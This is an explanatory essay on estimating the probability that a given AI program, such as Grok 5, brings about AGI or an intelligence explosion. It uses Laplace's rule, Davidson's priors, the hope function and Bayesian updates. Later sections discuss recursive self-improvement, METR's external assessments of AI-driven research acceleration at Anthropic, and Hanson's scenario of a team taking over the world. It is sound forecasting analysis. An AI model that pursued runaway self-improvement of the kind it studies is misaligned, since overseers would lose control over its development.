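Long-range estimates have shifted by years since 2022, and not always towards earlier dates. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date in its 2023 survey was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). That median was thirteen years earlier than the previous year's. In a later survey, it was 2042.

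On Metaculus, the date for "weakly general AI" moved the other way, from 2027 in August 2025 to February 2028 six months later and August 2028 by late July 2026. The forecast wait stayed at about two years between February and July 2026. Over the same five months, the date for the harder question about general AI moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032. The easier question's awkward conditions on training data and *Montezuma's Revenge* may explain some of this difference.

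The AI Futures Project's authors lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. After the METR estimate in November, all the authors thought an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's earlier median for such an AI was around 2030.

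In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi moved less far, putting the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting to one report, and thought they should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own progress.

Even good forecasters can reverse themselves this way, since they should already have made any change they could foresee. But when a careful group's median shifts by about three years in three months, outsiders should not treat any one of its dates as precise.

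### What the two errors imply for a single program

Claims about when AGI will arrive and forecasts of benchmark results come from different people. The head of an AI company can attract investors and staff by promising AGI soon, while a tournament participant is rewarded for accuracy and has learned that most dramatic changes don't happen on time. If the two groups had answered the same questions, the gap between them might have been much smaller.

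Passing a published test also differs from reaching AGI. A test gives companies a target, and they can spend heavily on that one ability. In 2022 Christiano noted that investment in automated theorem proving had historically been low, so there was plenty of room for a sudden effort. AGI requires a system to be good at nearly everything, so it can't arrive until the slowest ability is ready. If AGI needed ten separate abilities, and each had an 80% chance of being ready by a certain year, the chance of all ten being ready would be only 11%, assuming they are independent. In practice the abilities improve together, so the chance would be higher, but still below 80%.

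A modest delay matters far more for a claim about a specific program than for a forecast about the field. Suppose someone expects AGI in two years, but progress runs at 75% of the speed they assumed. AGI then arrives eight months late, which is still a very good forecast by the standards of this subject. But if they had named the model that would achieve it, they would probably be wrong, because AI companies replace their models every few months. The fact that past claims put AGI's arrival too early is therefore a strong reason to lower the probability for the next model, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI is near.

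People also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to raise the estimate, though a weaker one than it first appears. A critic might give a program a 20% chance of passing a very demanding test, and a 10% chance of being AGI if it passes. Assuming that AGI would certainly pass, the program's chance of being AGI is 2%. After learning how badly people underestimated AI at the Olympiad, the critic might double the first number to 40%. But AI reached gold without becoming AGI, so the critic also has a reason to lower the second number, perhaps to 6%. This raises the total only to 2.4%.

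The second number shouldn't be lowered for every test. Winning a mathematics contest requires little of what an AI researcher does, whereas a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research directly concerns the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. A surprising result from such a measurement, like the one METR reported in November, should change the estimate for a particular program much more than a gold medal should, if the measurement is right and the program is one of those doing the research.

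## Setting a starting probability

A starting probability, or prior, is the probability a person would give a program knowing only what kind of program it is. Evidence then raises or lowers that number. No program has achieved AGI, so a prior based on counting past successes would be zero, and no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. The forecaster therefore needs a method that gives a small positive probability even when there are no past successes.

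### Which past cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new case to, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Grok 5 belongs to several reference classes.

The widest reference class is all AI programs, including chess programs, spam filters and student projects. It has millions of members, but almost none of them could have become AGI, so their failure is hardly evidence about Grok 5. Programs whose makers hoped for AGI, such as Cyc, are a better match. But in that class, a program that one enthusiast wrote over a summer counts the same as one that cost billions, and we can only include programs whose makers' hopes were written down.

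Leading models, the best systems of their day, resemble Grok 5 most closely in how they work and what they can do. Forecasters can count them differently, because companies release several versions of each model, and versions with nearly the same design tend to fail together. Years of research are much easier to count. About seventy have passed since the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, the usual starting point for the field. But counting years gives a probability for the whole field, so the forecaster still has to decide how much of it to assign to Grok 5.

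### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the probability that an unbroken run of identical results will continue. His example was a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. The same reasoning works for a run of failures.

Suppose each trial has the same chance of success, p, but nobody knows what p is. Before the first trial, Laplace treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n, so it makes low values of p more plausible. To get the chance of success on the next trial, we average p, weighting each value by (1 − p)^n. We divide the area under p(1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), by the area under (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The result is 1/(n + 2).

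The table applies the rule to the four reference classes. The first three counts are guesses for illustration, since nobody has an agreed list.

| Reference class | Failures | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs of every kind | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Leading models, counting every version | 400 | 0.25% |
| Programs whose makers hoped for AGI | 40 | 2.4% |
| Years of research since 1956 | 70 | 1.4% a year |

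Grok 5 belongs to all of the first three classes, and the estimates based on them differ by a factor of more than 20,000. None of the classes contains a success, so each estimate depends entirely on how many failures are counted, and a critic can lower it by counting more.

The rule also gives an absurd starting probability. With no failures yet, it gives 1/2, so the first AI program ever written would have had a 50% chance of becoming AGI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to years of research. Someone using it in 1956, with each year as one trial, would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The probability should not depend on the length of a trial, but it would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

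These early mistakes also inflate the later estimates. At the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The rule counts only the record of failure as a reason for doubt, but people had another reason before they started: very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50%. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains.

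The forecaster chooses f, the probability of success on the first trial. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 1/f). Davidson's central choice, f = 1/300, is equivalent to starting with 300 imaginary trials, one of them a success, whereas Laplace's rule starts with only two, one of them a success. After 70 years without success, Davidson's choice gives a chance of 1/370, or about 0.27% a year, roughly a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

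Davidson used four reference classes to choose f. He called all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Value of f it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 as a cautious estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one, and at least 1/3,000 | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
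| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Of the reference classes, the conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. This problem is common, because the events people have counted carefully tend to be ordinary. For the most relevant class, Davidson had a list of 11 successful research efforts with a median duration of 75 years, and he had to allow for the failures it left out.

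He arrived at a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for f. If each calendar year from 1956 counts as a trial, f = 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Counting trials by growth in research effort gave 8%, and counting them by growth in the computing power used for AI gave 15%. These figures were higher because both inputs were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the years to 2036. After combining these models and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he settled on 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% for other inputs he found plausible.

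He finds that the long history of failed attempts to build AGI is only weak evidence that it is very unlikely soon, though people often argue otherwise. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 64 failures lower it only to 1/364, and if it starts at 1/1,000, they hardly change it. Someone who gives a very low probability must therefore have believed from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

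The formula also makes the choice of reference class less important. If f is 1/300 for a single program, the next program's chance is 0.29% after 40 failures and 0.14% after 400. This value of f is only an illustration, since Davidson chose it for a year of work by the whole field. The two chances differ by a factor of about two, compared with about ten under Laplace's rule. The forecaster now has to defend the choice of f, which depends on how hard the task looked at the outset.

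### Objections to the method

It is hard to judge the chance of AGI in 1957, but a forecaster can choose f by thinking about a longer period. Setting f at 1/300 is the same as giving AGI a 25% chance within the first hundred years of research, and people can debate that figure without picturing 1957. This is a reply to a commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, who called the framework useless because there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability.

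The assumption of a constant chance looks worse, because AGI was surely less likely in the first year of research than in the twentieth. Davidson tested this by building models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. When he gave these models the same chance of AGI over the first hundred years as the simple model, their yearly estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades. This agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three independent achievements were missing, and that researchers had been working on each since 1956, even Laplace's generous 20% chance of AGI by 2036 would drop to 0.8%. Real achievements in AI are far from independent, so that figure is too low, but knowing a little about the remaining work could still change the estimate a lot.

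Others asked whether the method would predict too many major breakthroughs. A comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the report, pointed out that the same prior should also apply to mind reading or a large extension of human life. Davidson had considered this, which is why one of his reference classes is technologies that other fields are trying to build. Ten such technologies, each with a 1/300 chance of success per year, would produce about one success every thirty years, which is fast but not ridiculous. If each had a 1/50 chance, they would produce one every five years, which is much harder to believe.

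Another comment on the same post argued for a higher prior. More people ask when AI will arrive as it gets closer, so a random person asking the question should expect to be near its arrival. If their number grows exponentially, half of them ask during the last doubling period before AI arrives. I don't find this convincing, because it assumes that interest keeps growing until AI arrives. Interest can also grow during a boom that ends in disappointment, and people asking in the middle of that boom would reason the same way.

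Hanson (2020) opened *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose readers have to search for them. Davidson listed his main inputs and offered a tool for changing them, but he set many of them by intuition, so his 8% is best treated as a result that depends on the inputs he chose.

He also left out what AI systems can do, which is the evidence most people would look at first. In 2021 he thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. He calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It did, but AI systems also became much more capable. In July 2026, the median forecast for the harder of Metaculus's two AGI questions was October 2032, which implies a chance of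 more than 50% by 2036. To get from 4.6% to 50%, the evidence he left out would have to be about 20 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The two definitions of AGI differ, so this is only a rough measure of how much the forecasters are relying on recent progress.

### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break the event into steps, without using past cases. To estimate the chance of a singularity within a century, Nielsen used three steps: people build human-level AI, the AI quickly makes itself far more intelligent, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. The estimate is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the step before.

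He then asked what range a reasonable person could defend for each step. He allowed 10% to 90% for the first two and 20% to 90% for the third, because he thought nobody understands intelligence well enough to justify a number outside those limits. The lowest values multiply to 0.2% and the highest to 73%, both of which he considered extreme. Using narrower limits for a more moderate person, he got a range of roughly 1% to 50%.

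A reader objected that the result depends on the number of steps. For example, someone could add a condition between the second and third steps, that the AI takes any interest in the physical world. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, since the third step's probability already included that condition. This is mathematically correct, but the reader answered that people wouldn't use the method that way. If they give 20% to 90% to each of the two resulting steps, the bottom of the overall range falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, even though nobody has learned anything.

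I think multiplying the probabilities of separate steps has a real weakness, because a person who wants a low answer can keep splitting steps. Twenty steps at 90% each multiply to only 12%. When a step is split, each piece should get a higher probability than the whole step had. If a step had a 50% chance, two equally difficult halves should get about 71% each. Each probability should also be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. An AI that has made itself far more intelligent has presumably overcome several obstacles, which is a reason to expect it to overcome the next.

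Chains can also err by leaving out other routes to a singularity. Another reader suggested that human-level AI might transform the world without becoming more intelligent, because software is easy to copy and can run fast. Nielsen's product does not include that route, so it would be too low for anyone who counts such a change as a singularity.

A third reader worried that the method gives a substantial probability to anything we know little about, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen answered with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot that orbits Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, engineers controlled their weight closely, and an extra teapot on board would have affected their steering. These are good reasons to give the teapot a tiny probability. The limits of 10% and 90% suit a step only when nobody has such reasons, and somebody often has them for a particular program. For example,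 Lenat could inspect Eurisko's code, and xAI can test Grok 5.

Nielsen's range also covers every program that anyone might build in a century, so a typical one gets only a small share of it.

### When failure raises the next chance

Under Laplace's rule and Davidson's formula, every failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial, but in a search through a limited number of places, a failure can raise it. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers if it is there. You open the drawers one at a time and don't find it.

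| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the next drawer | Chance it is anywhere in the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* explains the result by adding two imaginary locked drawers to represent the 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After seven turn out to be empty, the last real drawer is one of three left, so it has a one in three chance of containing the letter. The other two thirds of the probability is in the locked drawers, so the search as a whole looks less promising with each empty drawer.

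People can feel both changes at once and be right about both. Falk and her colleagues describe a geneticist who was expecting a phone call between ten and eleven while he examined flies that he first had to put to sleep. By half past ten he thought the call was less likely to come at all. He also grew more nervous about putting another batch to sleep, in case the phone rang and the flies woke up.

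*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a LessWrong discussion, applied the same idea to AI. Suppose someone in 2000 was 90% sure that AI was possible and would arrive by 2100, with every year equally likely. If AI still hadn't arrived, they should be 82% sure in 2050 that it would come by 2100, and 47% sure in 2090. The chance of it arriving in the next year would rise from 0.9% at the start to 1.6% in 2050 and 8% in the final year. Confidence should fall much sooner if they had expected AI close to a particular date. If they had expected it around 2050, give or take ten years, they should be only 17% sure by 2070.

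The hope function could apply to AI programs if AGI needs an unknown amount of computing power and each generation of models uses more than the last. Davidson considered someone who knows that AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. His own formula handles this case badly, giving more than a 50% chance of AGI by 10^23. He recommended spreading the 90% evenly over the twenty tenfold increases, which then correspond to the drawers. Each has a 4.5% chance at the start, and if the first nineteen fail, the last has a 31% chance.

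So a developer who says the next model has a better chance than the last isn't necessarily committing the gambler's fallacy. But the argument requires each program to try something new. If five companies train similar models of the same size, they are all testing the same approach. The argument also requires a finite number of approaches, and nobody knows how many there are. If there are thousands, each failure barely raises the next program's chance.

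A long search also does not show that its goal is near. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, modelled research with many possible projects, only one of which can succeed. They found that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. A company can therefore be right to keep building models while the total chance of success falls.

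### The limit set by the whole field

A program's chance of reaching AGI in a given period cannot exceed the chance that at least one program reaches it in that period, because if Grok 5 succeeds, then at least one program has succeeded. This limit applies whatever method a forecaster uses, as long as both probabilities use the same definition of AGI and the same dates.

The 5% for Eurisko exceeds this limit under both formulas above. In 1981, after 25 years of research, Laplace's rule gives the whole field a 3.7% chance of AGI within a year, and Davidson's formula with f = 1/300 gives 0.31%. Restarting the count in 1981, on the grounds that Eurisko was the first program of its kind, only raises Davidson's figure to 0.33%. Reaching 5% would then require f = 1/20, but Davidson thought anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify for a year's work by the entire field.

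To set a starting probability for Musk's 10% estimate, we can use the Metaculus forecasts from around November 2025. We take the median for the harder AGI question as June 2033, which was 91 months away. We also assume a constant hazard, meaning that AGI has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within six months is then 1 − 0.5^(6/91), or 4.5%. Six months covers the launch Musk had promised for early 2026, with a little time for testing.

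This is less than half of Musk's number, even though it covers every developer in the world. If xAI accounted for one-fifth of that chance, Grok 5's share would be 0.9%. The calculation for the easier question, about "weakly general AI", uses a median of November 2027.

| | Harder question | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | June 2033 | November 2027 |
| Any program within six months | 4.5% | 16% |
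| A developer with a one-fifth share | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | About 12 | About 3.4 |

The last row shows how strong xAI's private evidence would have to be. A probability of 0.9% means odds of about 1 to 111, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To get from the first to the second, Musk would need evidence about 12 times as probable if Grok 5 was going to be AGI as if it wasn't. With the weaker definition, the evidence would only have to be 3.4 times as probable. It is much easier to imagine someone getting evidence of that strength from a model's early results, but it would only justify 10% for a system that meets the weaker criteria.

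The one-fifth share is an assumption, chosen because a handful of companies were competing for the lead, and it strongly affects the result. With a share of one half, the starting probability under the harder definition would be 2.2%, and the ratio needed would fall to about 5. The constant hazard probably favours Musk, because it makes a singularity more likely to start in the first six months than in any later six months. Forecasters who expect the chance to rise as models improve would give those first six months less than 4.5%. A delay would also favour him by lengthening the period. If Grok 5 comes out in February 2027, the period is 15 months, and the chance for all developers rises to 11%.

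Musk's definition of AGI falls between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty, so the right figures for him probably lie between the two columns.

Musk could reject the Metaculus dates and coherently say 10% if he thought there was a 20% chance of somebody reaching AGI within six months, and that xAI was as likely to get there first as all its rivals combined. With a constant hazard, a 20% chance in six months implies a median wait of about 19 months. His public statements about AI in general are at least that optimistic, but he would still have to defend giving xAI a half share. If he thought its share was one fifth, he would have to believe there was a 50% chance of AGI within six months.

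## Changing the number on evidence about the program

The calculation of how strong Musk's private evidence would have to be was an example of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Laplace's rule, with 400 failures, gave the next leading model a 0.25% chance of being AGI. None of those models set off an intelligence explosion either, so the rule gives the same 0.25% chance that the next one will. A probability of 0.25% means odds of 1 to 399, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Raising the estimate from 0.25% to 5% therefore takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 399/19, or 21.

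If one of 400 leading models will set off an explosion, evidence that raises the estimate for a given model to 5% has to rule out 380 of the other 399 without ruling out that one. Even if that model is certain to have some feature, finding the feature justifies 5% only if no more than about one in 21 of the other leading models has it too. Anyone can apply this test by asking how many programs that did not set off an explosion had the same feature.

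### The usual evidence

Developers often point out that their new model is the best so far. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, about once every seven weeks. If a third of ordinary flagship models take the lead, and a model that will set off an explosion is certain to do so, the likelihood ratio is 3 and 0.25% becomes 0.75%. That increase is probably too large, because the 0.25% was already a figure for leading models, and raising it because the program is in the lead counts much of the same fact twice.

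A striking demonstration can be better evidence, depending on what it demonstrates. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how fast AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is best at, because both reward enormous persistence in collecting fairly easy gains. If he is right, a great proof is also evidence about self-improvement. But a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while a new design for an AI model may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

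Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose an ordinary model has a 5% chance of doing something astonishing on any one task, and a model that will set off an explosion is certain to. Success on a task chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the company tries 20 tasks and announces only the best result, an ordinary model has a 64% chance of producing something astonishing, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Rivals may also match the result, as OpenAI and Google did when both reached gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and then the result is no reason to give one program a higher number than the other.

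People inside a company may know things about an unreleased model that would justify a much higher estimate, but outsiders usually get only an announcement. Suppose the head of a company would talk up the next model 90% of the time if it was on course for AGI, and 60% of the time if it was merely good, because investors like to hear it. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises an estimate of 0.25% to about 0.4%.

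Insiders can also be sincere and wrong. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of a 2025 trial by METR, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is poor evidence about programmers today, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called such answers very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers to informal polls, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the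 whole company by the same amount.

Private information sometimes suggests faster progress than the public version does. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of the same document in which the company found it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR, which read that version, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, but the company had denied a factor of 2 more firmly in public than it did in private.

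### UberTool and Engelbart

Novelty, which was part of the case for Eurisko, is harder to judge because there are few similar programs to compare against. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in November 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange.

Hanson began with tools that help people improve other tools. If tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, all three can get better together. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had greatly changed the growth of the world economy. UberTool, his imaginary company, planned to create another by keeping its main improvements secret and using them to make its own developers more productive.

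The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 he gave a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco their first look at a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson asked what odds of that would have been reasonable.

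Engelbart's tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his colleagues dispersed. Hanson doubted that the team had failed for lack of an idea, and thought that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped them little. Effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should be any different.

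Engelbart's team had a new idea, tools that improved tools, talented people and an astonishing demonstration, so a project can have all of these without starting a singularity. We can't tell from one case how common that is. But even if the combination justified a likelihood ratio of 21, his team's chance should have stayed tiny. There have been at most three such bursts in history and a great many inventive teams, so a starting chance of 1 in 100,000 would have been generous, and multiplying it by 21 gives about 0.02%.

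Yudkowsky thought even farming set too low a standard for UberTool; he wanted an innovation on the scale of the first brains. He would also be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way. This second test seems weak to me, since a company that needs money has to talk about returns whatever it believes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, two months after its head had called for AI progress to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

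His more useful suggestion was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its further work or changes its own structure. He thought that recursivity and advantages that build on earlier ones together explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. A mouse makes a programmer's work easier, but it doesn't improve the brain the programmer uses to design the next mouse. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. Neither man had a way to measure recursivity in 2008.

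### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Cunningham and his co-authors have since proposed a way to measure it, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%;
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by 1%.

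As with r, the measure that Chan and colleagues use, progress can keep accelerating on its own only if the product is above 1.

By their estimate, the product reaches 1 if a one-point gain on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, or 60% of what is needed. In the simplest version of the model, an initial gain of 1 then leads to a further 0.6, which leads to 0.36, and so on, with the gains shrinking toward zero and adding up to 2.5. In September 2026 they concluded that such loops were "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves, though the loops appeared to be strengthening. The 9% is a rough figure based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's trial is a reason to be careful with such reports.

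In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September, the futurist and novelist Naam thought the threshold was much further away. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham's figures imply that 1.7 times would be enough. Noahpinion summarises his argument as saying that AI could automate only short stretches of the research process, that each increase in ability should bring a smaller increase in speed, and that overall progress showed no sign of accelerating. Naam admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

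Evidence against his last point appeared within six weeks, at least for one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. That assessment is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

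The table compares this estimate with the company's own evidence.

| Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | The share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Pace at least 1.5 times the earlier rate, but no sustained doubling | Published before the newest internal results |
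| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| METR's estimate from benchmark scores, November | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The public can't see most of the best evidence |

The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal results rule that out. In this case, private knowledge of unreleased systems was evidence, and an outside group had checked it.

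METR's finding is also more credible because its team had not expected it. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR had also been a demanding reviewer. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

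There are still good reasons for doubt. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two other warnings from METR. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster.

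The four results in the table also overlap. They describe the same acceleration at the same company, and at least two of them use much of the same benchmark data. Suppose a forecaster gives three such results a likelihood ratio of 3 each. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 27, which would raise an estimate of 0.25% to 6.3%. If all three reflect the same fact, the combined ratio is still 3 and the estimate rises only to 0.75%. Someone who counts three news stories about one acceleration as separate evidence can therefore pass 5% by mistake.

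### From a faster pace to an explosion

A company can double its pace without starting an explosion, because its pace may rise once and then stay at the new level. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. Even if AI made that process free, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

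The Decoder reports that human review has likewise become the new bottleneck for Anthropic's code, now that Claude writes so much of it. The Indian Express reports that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

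A second doubling within a few months would be much stronger evidence if it came after one particular model had taken over most of the research, and without faster growth in staff or computing power. A model setting off an explosion would probably produce that pattern. An ordinary model might produce the first doubling but rarely the second. If the probabilities of the pattern were 80% and 3%, the likelihood ratio would be about 27, more than enough to raise the estimate from 0.25% to 5%.

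Such evidence may be difficult to collect. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. If a test is too easy to separate the best models, finding no acceleration on it is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Finding none on a test that would probably have detected it is stronger evidence. If nine in ten models that would start an explosion would show a large research speed-up on such a test, and three in ten ordinary models would, then finding no large speed-up has a likelihood ratio of 1/7. That lowers an estimate of 0.25% to about 0.04%.

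### Whether the old failures still count

People who think the record of past failures is out of date can now point out that most earlier leading models did little to speed up the research behind their successors, whereas Anthropic's recent ones apparently do a great deal. The older models' failure to start a singularity may therefore be weak evidence about whether the recent ones will.

Sceptics reply that every generation has had a reason to think its programs were different. Simon had a machine that proved theorems, and Lenat had heuristics that improved heuristics. If people say their programs are different whether or not it is true, hearing it again has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate. Experts have found such reasons convincing before and been wrong, so a new one deserves some suspicion, but someone still has to examine it.

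The current reason is better than most of the earlier ones because it concerns AI research itself and an outside group has measured the effect. But it differs from them only in degree. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI has long had feedback loops, and they estimate that the present one is still too weak to sustain itself. The old failures therefore deserve less weight than they did a few years ago, but I would not discard them.

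If the first program had a 1 in 300 chance of starting a singularity, dropping 400 past failures from Davidson's formula raises the next program's chance only from 0.14% to 0.33%. To justify a much higher number, a forecaster needs a positive reason to expect success, such as evidence that the feedback loop is close to its threshold.

For example, two forecasters might disagree about the chance that Anthropic's next leading model will set off an intelligence explosion before its successor replaces it. A forecaster who still counts the old failures starts at 0.25%. One who doesn't might start with a 20% chance of an explosion within a year across the whole field and divide it equally among 20 leading models, which gives each model 1%, four times the first forecaster's estimate.

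Both then learn that Anthropic's pace has doubled. Suppose 90% of explosion-starting models would come from a company reported to have doubled its pace. If Anthropic builds 30% of the leading models, the finding also applies to 30% of the ordinary ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. The 90% is a high estimate, because METR's report covers only Anthropic and a rival may have sped up just as much.

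| | Old failures count | Old failures don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.25% | 1% |
| Starting odds | 1 to 399 | 1 to 99 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Odds afterwards | 1 to 133 | 1 to 33 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.75% | 2.9% |
| Ratio needed to reach 5% | 21 | 5.2 |

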